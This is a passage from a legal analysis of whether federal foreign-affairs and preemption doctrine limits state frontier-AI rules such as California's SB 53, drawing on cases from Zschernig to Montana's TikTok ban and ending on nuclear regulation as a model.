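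The clauses work best when the federal government also wants to regulate. They help little if federal policy is to have few binding rules, because there may be no equivalent federal rule for a company to follow instead. Thompson Coburn notes that companies in Illinois would have to comply with state law even if federal regulators considered binding rules premature. If Congress made light regulation a federal purpose, a court might find that the state laws obstructed it. The clauses also cannot save a state law if a court decides that the whole subject belongs to the federal government, because that ruling doesn't require a conflict between state and federal law.

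Newsom's proposed shutdown power would conflict with federal authority more directly than anything in SB 53. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model that the armed forces were using, the company might have to choose between the state's order and its federal contract. The Legislature could avoid much of this problem by applying SB 53's contract clause to the new power, but California could not then stop some of the models it considered most dangerous.

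## Does foreign-affairs law already bar state rules on frontier AI?

Foreign-affairs preemption is the existing legal doctrine closest to Frazier's claim that states may not act at all. Its dormant form can void a state law even when that law conflicts with no federal act. But the Supreme Court has struck down only one state law on this ground, in 1968, and that law had little in common with SB 53. A state rule aimed at foreigners would be much more likely to be struck down.

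### An inheritance in Oregon

An Oregon resident died in 1962 without a will, leaving heirs in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their country gave Americans similar rights and let the heirs receive the money "without confiscation". Otherwise, the state could take the property. In practice, the law kept estates from people in communist countries.

In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law because of its effect on foreign relations. It did so even though states traditionally control inheritance and the Justice Department had said that applying the law in this one case would not unduly interfere with foreign relations. According to Justia's *State Laws Affecting Foreign Relations*, the Court found the effect "persistent and subtle" because state probate courts were notorious for denying payments to people in communist countries.

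In 1947 the Court had upheld a simpler California law, whose only test was whether Americans could inherit in the heir's country. A judge could usually apply that test by reading the other country's statute. Oregon's law made judges decide whether a foreign government could be trusted, which is much closer to diplomacy. SB 53 does not require California officials to judge any foreign government.

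*Zschernig* is still a worrying precedent for states, because the Court found a foreign-policy problem that federal officials had played down. Deeks and Eichensehr want the executive branch to file briefs telling judges when a state law really interferes with federal policy, but the government filed such a brief in *Zschernig* and it did not sway the Court.

### Burma sanctions and Holocaust insurance

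In later cases, the Court looked for a federal policy that the state law obstructed. In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law that largely barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. Three months later, Congress imposed milder sanctions, gave the president power to tighten or lift them, and called for a common strategy with other countries. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court unanimously held that the federal statute preempted the state law. The Court reasoned that the president could not offer Burma's rulers full relief from American sanctions if Massachusetts kept its own in place. The appeals court had also relied on *Zschernig*, but the Supreme Court declined to rule on that ground.

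A challenger can rely on *Crosby* only where Congress has legislated. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more useful to opponents of SB 53, because it did not depend on a federal statute and concerned a disclosure law. Many European insurers had never paid out on policies that Jewish families bought before the Second World War. California ordered insurers doing business in the state to disclose the policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their licenses.

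In 2000, President Clinton agreed with Germany that its government and companies would pay 10 billion marks into a fund for victims of the Nazis. In return, the United States promised to tell American courts that its foreign policy favored resolving claims through the fund. The agreement did not expressly override state law, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that California's disclosure rule obstructed the president's policy.

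The majority also suggested a way to limit *Zschernig*. A judge might strike down a state law without finding a conflict with federal policy if the state was simply taking a position on foreign policy and had no serious claim to be carrying out a traditional state responsibility. If the state was carrying out such a responsibility, the judge would look for a conflict. The suggestion was not part of the holding, and Justia notes that later courts would have to decide whether to adopt it.

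Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought *Zschernig* applied most clearly to state laws that criticize foreign governments. She also worried about judges becoming "the expositors of the Nation's foreign policy". Justice Clarence Thomas, the only member of the 2003 Court still serving, joined her dissent.

### What a president cannot do alone

California once taxed multinational companies on a share of their worldwide income. Allied governments protested, Britain passed legislation that would let it retaliate, and the executive branch had at times opposed the method. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld the tax. Congress had considered bills to ban the method but passed none. The Court held that the executive branch's policy statements could not substitute for such a law, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over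 foreign commerce.

A state law can therefore annoy American allies and still be valid. *Barclays* is an imperfect precedent for AI, because Congress had known about the tax for years and had left it alone, while SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

The Court set a firmer limit on presidential power in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. Officials had not told him of his treaty right to contact the Mexican consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review his conviction and those of about fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

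The Supreme Court held that neither the international ruling nor Bush's memorandum bound Texas, which executed Medellín later that year. State courts did not have to enforce the ruling unless Congress passed legislation implementing the treaties behind it, and the president could not implement them on his own. The Court distinguished *Garamendi* as one of a narrow set of cases in which presidents had made agreements to settle claims between Americans and foreign governments or citizens.

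### Sedition as a federal subject

Supporters of exclusive federal authority could find a better analogy in *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), a case about internal security. Pennsylvania had sentenced Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organizer, to 20 years in prison for sedition against the United States. Pennsylvania's highest court overturned the conviction, and the US Supreme Court affirmed that decision, reasoning that federal sedition laws were pervasive, the federal interest was dominant, and state prosecutions might disrupt federal enforcement.

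State AI laws raise a similar worry when they require a company to report a deadly attack using stolen model weights while the FBI is still watching the spies. But the Court in *Nelson* relied on several federal statutes on sedition, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on frontier model safety. The decision also left states free to punish sabotage and violence. In 1959, the Court let New Hampshire investigate subversion directed against the state itself. By analogy, California could argue that it is protecting its own residents from a model and leaving national defense to the federal government.

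### The dispute over the doctrine's constitutional basis

The Supreme Court has often written as if the states had no role in foreign relations. In 1942, for example, it wrote that "Power over external affairs is not shared by the States". Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution supports the dormant doctrine that the Court later based on such statements.

Law professor Michael Ramsey argues that the Constitution contains no general ban on states intruding on foreign relations. If it did, Article I, section 10 would not have needed to bar states from making treaties or keeping troops in peacetime, and the Supremacy Clause would not have needed to mention treaties. Another law professor, Jack Goldsmith, describes *Zschernig* preemption as federal common law, which is made by judges.

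Defenders of the doctrine can argue that "the executive power", which Article II gives the president, includes the conduct of foreign relations, and that states must not interfere with it. They could also read section 10 as a list of only the most dangerous acts, which leaves courts to deal with subtler ones. But even a broad presidential power over diplomacy would not by itself void a state law before the president has used that power. Ramsey's view also fits better with Hamilton's test in *Federalist* No. 32.

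The doctrine survives, though the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) calls it "controversial and mostly moribund". A judge who doubted its basis would probably be reluctant to extend it from inheritance by people in communist countries to state rules on AI safety.

### The Ninth Circuit's test

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has used the doctrine more readily than the Supreme Court. Its main precedent is *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012). California had given victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs extra time to sue over unpaid life insurance. Turkey denies that the killings were genocide, and US presidents had opposed officially recognizing the term. An eleven-judge panel unanimously struck down the law, although it did not conflict with any federal statute or treaty.

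The Ninth Circuit asks whether a law's real purpose falls within a traditional state responsibility, and whether the law intrudes on the federal power over foreign affairs. An incidental or indirect effect abroad does not count as an intrusion. In one case, California said its law regulated insurance, which states have done for generations. The judges thought the law's real purpose was to help a particular group of people harmed by a foreign government. They also found an intrusion, because the law took a political position on a sensitive foreign-policy question and would have required courts to decide who had fled persecution.

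The court does not strike down every local act that offends a foreign government. In 2016, it let the city of Glendale keep a statue honoring women whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery, despite complaints that the statue interfered with American diplomacy. Memorials are a normal part of local government, and the statue had no legal effect on anyone in Japan.

A 2020 ruling on climate policy helps California more. California and the Canadian province of Quebec had linked their markets for greenhouse-gas permits, so a company in one could use permits from the other. The first Trump administration sued, arguing that the link undermined the president's ability to negotiate a better climate deal than the Paris Agreement. A federal judge in Sacramento rejected the foreign-affairs claim, finding no clear federal policy that directly conflicted with California's program and too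 little evidence that the program intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs. The Biden administration later dropped the appeal.

California won that case even though it had made an arrangement with a foreign government, and SB 53 involves no such arrangement. But other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge's decision. New York and Illinois are also outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there could apply a different test to those states' laws.

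### The Boulder climate case

The Supreme Court may soon give clearer guidance in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over the local costs of climate change, accusing the companies of selling fossil fuels while hiding the dangers. The Colorado Supreme Court voted five to two in May 2025 to let the suit continue, according to Legal Planet, an environmental law blog.

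The majority held that the federal power over foreign affairs did not preempt Boulder's claims, according to Bond Case Briefs' *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025). The Climate Litigation Database reports that the two dissenters would have blocked the international part of the case because of federal "primacy in foreign affairs". Courts elsewhere have also disagreed about climate suits. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* contrasts a 2023 decision in favor of Honolulu with a 2021 federal appeals decision against New York City.

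The Trump administration supports the oil companies. Deputy Solicitor General Sarah Harris told the Supreme Court that such suits "severely interfere with the federal government's constitutional and statutory responsibilities", according to E&E News' *Supreme Court sets date for blockbuster climate case*. Former officials have filed briefs on both sides. *Brief of Amici Curiae Senior Foreign Affairs Officials* (Pompeo, Baker and colleagues, 2026) supports the companies.

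At the argument on October 5, 2026, Exxon's lawyer made a claim much like Frazier's, that the structure of the Constitution leaves only federal law to govern this kind of harm across borders. Drugmand (2026) reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that Justice Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported such a principle. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people often sue in their own state over harm caused by conduct elsewhere. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" limiting the role of states in disputes over interstate pollution.

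As of early December, the Court had not ruled. It may not reach the foreign-affairs question, because neither question it agreed to hear expressly mentions the doctrine. Several justices also asked whether the Court could hear the case before the Colorado courts had finished with it. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, told Legal Planet that the companies had written little about the foreign-affairs theory in their briefs.

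A broad win for the companies would still matter for AI. Camacho thinks it could provide a template for arguing that state tort law doesn't reach other harms that spread across borders. That argument would readily apply to a pandemic started with an AI model's help. The ruling might stop the victims from suing the developer under state law, but courts would have to go further to void a state rule about publishing safety plans.

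The Court might instead hold only that Colorado cannot apply its law to polluters in other states. That ruling would pose little risk to California's AI rules, because most leading AI developers are based in the state. The risk would be greater for New York and Illinois, which regulate many companies whose work takes place elsewhere.

### SB 53's publication duty

Under the Ninth Circuit's test, California would start by showing that SB 53 has an ordinary safety purpose. States have long made companies disclose dangers to the public, and SB 53 applies to developers regardless of nationality. Although the law mentions weapons, a state can try to protect residents from poisoning without taking a position on foreign policy.

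A challenger would cite *Garamendi*, where the Court struck down a California law that also required only disclosure. But that law required records of old transactions in Europe while the president was settling claims over those transactions with European governments. SB 53 requires companies to disclose information about their current models and precautions, and it does not interfere with any comparable settlement.

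The challenger might also argue that published risk assessments would help China understand American models, but the developer could redact the sensitive parts on national-security grounds. Chinese engineers might still learn something from the rest, but that would be an indirect effect of a rule meant to inform the public. SB 53 would probably survive this challenge.

### A state license to release a model

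Suppose California went further than SB 53 and required a developer to get a state license before releasing a frontier model. Licensing is a traditional state function, so the purpose would be easy to defend if officials looked only at dangers such as help with making pathogens. But the effects abroad could be much larger. Refusing a license might keep a new model from customers in Japan or Britain, or delay a release that the federal government wanted for its competition with China.

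California could reduce this problem by requiring a license only to offer the model in the state, so the developer could release it elsewhere while waiting for approval. That would not work for an open-weight model, which a company cannot withhold from a single state. To control the release of such a model within its borders, California would have to control it everywhere.

*Barclays* suggests that complaints from foreign governments would not be enough to void the license. The license would be harder to defend if the state told officials to refuse it whenever a model might strengthen a hostile army, because officials would then have to judge the intentions and abilities of foreign governments, which is close to what the Court rejected in *Zschernig*. A license based on neutral safety tests might survive a foreign-affairs challenge, but it would be more vulnerable than a disclosure law. It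 would also face a stronger objection under the dormant Commerce Clause.

State rules would be easier to challenge if Congress created its own system for approving or blocking releases. If the commerce secretary cleared a model for sale to allies but California refused to license its release, a judge could find that the refusal conflicted with a federal statute, as in *Crosby*, without using the dormant doctrine.

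### A state ban on sharing weights with foreigners

A state ban on giving model weights to foreigners would be the easiest of these laws to strike down. Its evident purpose would be to keep a strategic technology from other countries, which is a foreign-policy decision. California could say it wanted to prevent theft, but a ban on voluntary sharing has little to do with theft. The ban would also have a direct effect abroad, because it would target foreign companies and governments.

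A court might reach that result without *Zschernig*. Congress has given the president power over exports of sensitive technology, including the power to treat allies and rivals differently. A blanket state ban would take away some of that flexibility, as the Massachusetts law did in dealings with Burma. For example, it could stop a company from placing weights in a British data center even if the federal government approved.

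The ban might also prevent foreign engineers who live lawfully in California from doing their jobs, which would raise a separate equal-protection problem under the Fourteenth Amendment. It would amount to a ban on open-weight models, since anyone can download published weights.

California could address much of the security risk with a neutral rule requiring developers to protect unreleased weights from anyone without authorization, including American criminals and foreign spies. SB 53 already makes large developers describe how they do this, and a stricter version would still look like an ordinary safety law.

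### An agreement with China or with allies

An international agreement on AI could change these answers, depending on its legal form. If the Senate approved a treaty that took effect as domestic law without further legislation, the treaty would override conflicting state laws under the Supremacy Clause. If a treaty needed legislation, Congress could pass a statute to carry it out. A political declaration would change very little, because it would create no law for courts to enforce.

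The hardest case would be a binding AI safety agreement that the president made without Congress. Under *Garamendi*, an agreement the president makes alone can displace state law even if its text doesn't say so. But in *Medellín* the Court treated this power as a narrow one for settling claims, and an AI safety agreement would instead govern what companies do in the future. It is therefore unclear whether a president could use one to override SB 53.

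None of the main AI agreements the United States had joined by the end of 2025 came close to barring state rules on frontier AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and put no duties on AI companies. The United States also signed a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights in September 2024 but had not ratified it.

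A future agreement might not conflict with every state rule. Suppose the United States and China agreed to warn each other when a model gained a dangerous ability, and to keep the warnings secret. A California developer could comply by redacting the warning from its published risk summary, as SB 53 allows. If the agreement instead required developers to publish their safety plans, SB 53 would support it.

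State licensing would be harder to reconcile with such an agreement. If the United States promised its allies prompt access to new American models, a state that delayed a release could put the country in breach. A ban on sharing weights with foreigners would conflict more directly with a promise to let allied companies hold them.

### The December 2025 executive order

Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that President Trump's December 2025 executive order could not by itself preempt any state AI law. A company that ignored SB 53 because of the order would still be breaking California law.

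The order could matter indirectly if the government used it as evidence of a foreign policy. It declares the goal of sustaining American "global AI dominance" through light national regulation. Government lawyers could argue that strict state laws obstruct this goal, as California's insurance law obstructed the president's policy toward Germany. But the order is not an agreement with another country, and its goal is too general to show how a published safety plan would interfere with it. *Barclays* and *Medellín* are strong precedents against letting a president displace state law this way.

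The order's drafters seem to have grown more cautious about catastrophic risk. A leaked draft criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose such a risk. The final order mentions neither. Bullock judged that this reduced the chance of an attack on SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

Bullock expected the order's funding provisions to have the most effect on state legislation. They direct the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband money, from a pool of more than $21 billion, from states whose AI laws it considers onerous, as far as the law allows. Smaller states with large rural populations would find it hardest to give up their share, while California and New York can better afford to lose the money and keep their laws.

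### What the Justice Department has argued

The Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which created the task force on January 9, lists burdens on interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations as grounds for suing states. It does not mention foreign affairs, but its final ground, that a law is "otherwise unlawful", is broad enough to include a foreign-affairs claim.

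In April, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The department argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the complaint did not discuss effects on other states. The department's announcement did not mention the Task Force, so the case may not have been the Task Force's own work.

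That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not ask developers to treat people differently by race or sex. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had also repealed its law by July. The case is therefore a political success for the administration but gives other states little guidance on whether they may regulate catastrophic risk.

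In August, the Justice Department supported xAI's First Amendment challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. The government argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned about heavy state regulation, but took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. The judge had already denied xAI a temporary restraining order, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

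In November, the Justice Department set up another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53. It has made foreign-affairs arguments elsewhere, including in suits it filed in May 2025 against New York and Vermont over laws that make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage. To make the same argument against SB 53, it would have to name a foreign policy that the law obstructs, and a general wish for American dominance in AI would probably not be enough.

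## State bans on Chinese AI applications

State bans on Chinese software reach much further into foreign affairs than state laws on frontier AI safety. On January 31, 2025, Texas banned state employees from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, which had drawn worldwide attention days earlier. New York and Virginia soon followed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Three States Ban DeepSeek Use on State Devices and Networks* (2025). These governments named a foreign power as the threat, which SB 53 does not do.

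By May 2025, about a dozen states had restricted DeepSeek on at least some government devices, some by statute and others by executive order. Deeks and Eichensehr, who give that count, also found that 39 states had restricted TikTok on government devices. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* and the states' own announcements show some of the variety:

| State | Products | Where the ban applies |
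|---|---|---|
| Texas | DeepSeek, the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8, and three investment apps; many more since January 2026 | State employees and devices |
| New York, Virginia, Iowa | DeepSeek | Government devices or networks |
| Alabama, Tennessee | DeepSeek and Manus, an AI agent | Government devices or networks |
| Arkansas, Georgia, South Dakota | DeepSeek, RedNote and Lemon8 | Government devices or networks |
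| Pennsylvania | DeepSeek | The state Treasury's computers |

None of these bans stops a resident from using DeepSeek on a personal phone at home.

States mostly cite espionage and data security as reasons for the bans. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas warned of "data-harvesting AI and social media apps". Tech.co's *NY State First To Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices* quotes New York's directive, which cited "foreign government surveillance and censorship", and notes that DeepSeek stores user data on servers in China. In Alabama, Governor Kay Ivey told agency heads that DeepSeek and Manus posed "unacceptable risks" to privacy and security because of their data collection and ties to the Chinese government, Government Technology reported.

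In January 2026, Texas added 26 names to its list of prohibited technologies. They include Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and other AI developers, along with makers of cameras, batteries and televisions. Texas Cyber Command, a state agency that Governor Abbott set up in 2025, chose them after its own threat assessment, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). Texas therefore made its own judgment about foreign threats, but only to decide what state employees could use.

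These reasons have little to do with catastrophic risk. An app can send tax records to Beijing without helping someone make a pathogen, and an American model that never leaks data might still be dangerous. A state agency could avoid sending data to China by running DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, but any dangerous knowledge in the model would still be there.

### A state as a buyer

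A state that chooses its own software acts much like any other customer. Under the market-participant exception, the dormant Commerce Clause does not limit a state's own buying and selling the way it limits state regulation. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court let South Dakota sell cement from a state-owned plant to its own residents first during a shortage. A law forcing private plants to favor South Dakotans would have been much harder to defend.

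By the same reasoning, Alabama can refuse to install DeepSeek even though an out-of-state seller loses some business. The exception may be weaker when the seller is foreign, because the Court said in the cement case that it might review burdens on foreign commerce more strictly.

The exception also does not exempt a state from federal statutes. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. In 1986, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this policy, because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had assigned a federal agency to regulate. The Court relied on that decision in *Crosby*, when it struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted only purchases by the state's own agencies.

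A state's reason for refusing to buy therefore matters. Alabama rejects DeepSeek because the app would handle the state's data, whereas Massachusetts rejected companies for what they did in Burma, even if their products worked well. A state AI rule could start to resemble the Massachusetts law if it barred contracts with any company that used a Chinese model anywhere in its business, even for work unrelated to the state.

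A 2023 Florida law, SB 264, bars state agencies from signing contracts that would give companies controlled by China access to personal information. That restriction is closely tied to a risk created by the contract itself. An earlier Florida law barred companies from public contracts if they, or any related company, did business in Cuba. A federal appeals court struck down that law in 2013 because it went beyond federal sanctions.

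New Jersey also tried to defend its Russia sanctions as a purchasing decision. After losing to Kyocera in court, it limited its list to people and companies under federal sanctions, according to Deeks and Eichensehr. That made the law legally safer, but the state could no longer decide for itself whom to punish.

Bans on government devices are easier to defend. In 2023, a federal judge dismissed academics' First Amendment challenge to Texas's ban on TikTok on state-owned devices and networks. The ban was not entirely an internal matter, because it affected research and teaching at public universities, but people could still use TikTok on their own devices and networks.

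### Montana's TikTok ban

Montana went further in May 2023 by banning TikTok throughout the state. The law would have fined TikTok, and any app store that offered it, $10,000 a day, though it set no penalties for users. TikTok and some of its users sued before the law took effect.

A federal judge blocked Montana's TikTok ban in November 2023 in *Alario v. Knudsen*. Montana called the ban a consumer protection measure, meant to keep residents' data from the Chinese government. The judge saw a "pervasive undertone of anti-Chinese sentiment" and thought the state was trying to make its own foreign policy. Applying the Ninth Circuit's test from the Armenian insurance case, he held that the law probably intruded on the federal foreign-affairs power.

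The judge also found that the law probably conflicted with federal investment law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, was then negotiating with TikTok over how to protect Americans' data. CFIUS could have let the app continue with conditions, but such a deal would have been worth less to TikTok if states could still ban the app. The judge thought the law probably violated the First Amendment and the dormant Commerce Clause too, so he would have blocked it even without the foreign-affairs ruling.

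Montana appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the case was still pending in October 2025. Meanwhile, Congress passed a law in 2024 banning TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. In September 2025, President Trump determined that a planned sale would satisfy the law.

These events help Montana because the Supreme Court accepted data security as a strong enough reason for Congress to restrict the app. But they also make preemption more likely, because federal law now lets TikTok operate after a qualifying sale, and a statewide ban would take away much of what the company gained by selling.

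### Arkansas's limits on land and crypto mining

Two 2023 Arkansas laws restrict what people and businesses connected to China and several other countries can own. Act 636 keeps "prohibited foreign parties" from buying farmland and keeps businesses they control from buying any real estate in the state. Act 174 bars them from owning any part of a business that mines cryptocurrency. Owners who break either law must sell, and those who refuse can face fines or up to two years in prison, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Federal Judge Halts Enforcement of Arkansas Foreign Ownership Restrictions*.

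Arkansas's Act 636 also created an Office of Agricultural Intelligence to collect information on unlawful foreign holdings of farmland and report violations to the state attorney general, as the court's order in *Eagle v. Ward* (2024) describes. In October 2023, the state used the law to order a company linked to China National Chemical Company to sell 160 acres, the first time any state had enforced a law of this kind, according to Hightower (2026) in *Major changes to federal foreign ownership reporting loom*.

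Jones Eagle, a cryptocurrency mining company, sued in November 2024 after Arkansas officials investigated it. Its owner, Qimin Chen, is an American citizen born in China. In December 2024, a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing both laws against the company, finding that federal law on foreign investment and related subjects probably preempted them. In April 2025, the same court blocked restrictions under Act 174 in a second case, brought by a trade association, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Temporarily Halts Arkansas Rules on Foreign Crypto Firms* (2025).

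Arkansas had taken its list of countries from federal arms-trafficking rules, but that did not save the laws. The federal government may distrust a country and still approve a particular investment from it, and a state that bans every such investment takes that choice away.

The state appealed, and the Eighth Circuit heard arguments on January 14, 2026 (KTLO, *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership and crypto*, 2026). The court had not ruled by July, when Pittman's *Foreign Ownership of Ag Land* reviewed the litigation.

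### Florida's land law

Florida's SB 264 also limits land ownership by people from seven countries, with the strictest rules for people domiciled in China. They generally cannot buy property in Florida unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. Those with a work or student visa may buy one home on up to two acres if it is more than five miles from a military base. People domiciled in China must also register property they already own, and every buyer in Florida must sign an affidavit of compliance.

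Four Chinese citizens living in Florida and a real estate company sued, arguing that the law discriminated against them and that federal review of foreign investment preempted it. In February 2024, the appeals court temporarily blocked Florida from enforcing the law against two of them because it thought their preemption claim would probably succeed.

In *Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit held 2–1 that none of the plaintiffs could challenge Florida's ban on property purchases by people domiciled in China. Three of them planned to stay in Florida indefinitely, so under state law they were domiciled there. The fourth had no definite plan to buy property. The court therefore did not decide whether Florida may ban these purchases.

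The court found that federal law probably did not preempt Florida's registration and affidavit rules. Neither rule stopped a sale that the federal government might allow, and the information they collected could help federal officials review purchases. Florida had also chosen countries that the federal government already listed as adversaries or sponsors of terrorism.

Judge Charles Wilson pointed out in dissent that Florida regulates purchases of single homes, which Congress had excluded from CFIUS review. He also noted that Massachusetts shared the federal government's goals in Burma and still lost its case, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law*. This is a fair objection to the majority's view that registration is merely helpful, since Congress has its own reporting system and may have wanted only one.

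The plaintiffs then dropped the case, so Florida can enforce its purchase ban even though no appellate court has ruled it constitutional. In a Texas case, a federal appeals court agreed that three Chinese visa holders could not challenge the state's land law, because the law applied only to people domiciled in China. In another Texas case, a judge rejected the argument that the CFIUS statute preempts state law, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Case Law Index Corporate Farming and Land Ownership Laws*.

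The Arkansas and Florida decisions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Arkansas required owners to give up property, while the parts of Florida's law that the court approved only required people to provide information. The Eighth Circuit could still create a real disagreement if it upholds the Arkansas laws or takes a stricter view of state action in general.

### Encouragement from Washington

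In March 2025, two members of the US House Intelligence Committee, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood, asked governors to ban DeepSeek from government devices. They warned that users were sharing sensitive documents with the Chinese Communist Party, as quoted in Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. They wrote to 47 governors, according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025), presumably because Texas, New York and Virginia had already banned DeepSeek.

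States also acted before much of the federal government. The Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek in January 2025, but the Department of Homeland Security did not order all civilian agencies to remove it until July 2026. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the department published the order only in October. The order covers DeepSeek's own products and outside services that use its models, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) notes that the order does not restrict private use.

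Officials who want the federal government to control frontier AI have had little reason to object to these bans. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump told White House advisers not to propose preempting lawful state rules on governments' own purchase and use of AI. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception. An official can therefore consistently support a ban on DeepSeek on state computers and oppose SB 53.

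The Capitolist reported that in 2023 the Justice Department, then under President Biden, supported the challenge to Florida's land law, which restricts private people. The department argued that the law was discriminatory and did not ask the court to protect federal control of foreign affairs. Its filing is therefore weak evidence that federal officials consider national security solely a federal matter.

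### What the bans imply for frontier AI

Defenders of state authority can cite the DeepSeek bans against Frazier's broadest claim, that national security belongs exclusively to the federal government. If that were true, it would be improper for a governor to assess Chinese espionage, even to protect state computers, and members of Congress would have been wrong to ask governors for help. States evidently may form their own judgments about security and act on them.

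That argument gives California little support, because SB 53 regulates private companies. A state acting as a buyer is much like a business, which can refuse to use a product but cannot make its neighbors do the same. Letters from two members of Congress cannot give states more power either. An advocate of exclusive federal authority could accept every ban on government devices and still argue that only Congress may regulate the companies that make AI models.

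The land and TikTok cases are closer to SB 53 because they involve state rules for private people. They show that a state can invoke safety or consumer protection and still lose. Opponents could cite the Montana case to argue that a judge should look past California's stated purpose and treat SB 53 as national-security policy.

Montana singled out a Chinese-owned company and ordered it to stop operating, while SB 53 requires developers from any country to disclose information. The Florida ruling is a better precedent for California because the court accepted a disclosure duty that openly targeted people connected to China, and a neutral duty should be easier to defend. However, courts in California, New York and Illinois do not have to follow the Eleventh Circuit, and the ruling was an early one about whether the plaintiffs were likely to win.

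California's position would weaken if it started to block models. If it banned a model while federal officials were still negotiating safeguards with the developer, the state would be interfering with those talks much as Montana interfered with the talks over TikTok, even if the developer was American. If California only required the developer to publish its safety plan, the negotiations could continue.

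Suppose instead that Moonshot AI, one of the companies on Texas's list, published weights that could help a novice make a pathogen. California could keep the model off its own computers, but that would do almost nothing to prevent an attack. A ban on all Chinese models would face the same objections as Montana's law and would not cover equally dangerous American ones. A safety rule for every developer would be easier to defend in court but hard to enforce against a company in Beijing with no property in California.

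California could try to regulate American companies that host Moonshot's model, but SB 53 does not cover a company that only runs someone else's weights. A new state law could cover hosts without mentioning China, but it could not stop residents from downloading the weights from a foreign website. Washington could pressure Moonshot in more ways through its authority over trade, but it could not recall weights that people had already copied.

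## Nuclear power as a model of federal primacy

Nuclear power is an obvious precedent for federal control of a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A reactor accident could contaminate several states, and a federal agency decides whether each plant is safe enough to run. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe nuclear power as a field where Congress has long considered federal expertise essential. They think the same reasoning applies best to general-purpose AI models and their most extreme risks. But Congress built federal control of nuclear safety through a series of statutes, and it left states enough power to help stop a finished reactor from opening.

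### From monopoly to licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a federal monopoly. A new Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Private companies could own neither, so states had no private nuclear industry to regulate.

In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act to let companies build and run reactors under federal licenses. Justice Byron White later wrote that the government had "relaxed its monopoly" and that states would keep their traditional role in regulating electricity. The 1954 Act left unclear whether states could also set their own rules on radiation.

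Companies were still reluctant to build, because a single accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy insurance, promised federal money for damage beyond it, and capped total liability. A shared fund has since largely replaced the federal money. After a serious accident, the owner of every large reactor in the country would have to contribute to it. Insurance and the fund together would cover about $16 billion. Courts generally use the law of the state where the accident happened to decide who deserves compensation.

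The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the NRC keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility, and they doubt that most state agencies could match its technical staff.

### Agreement states

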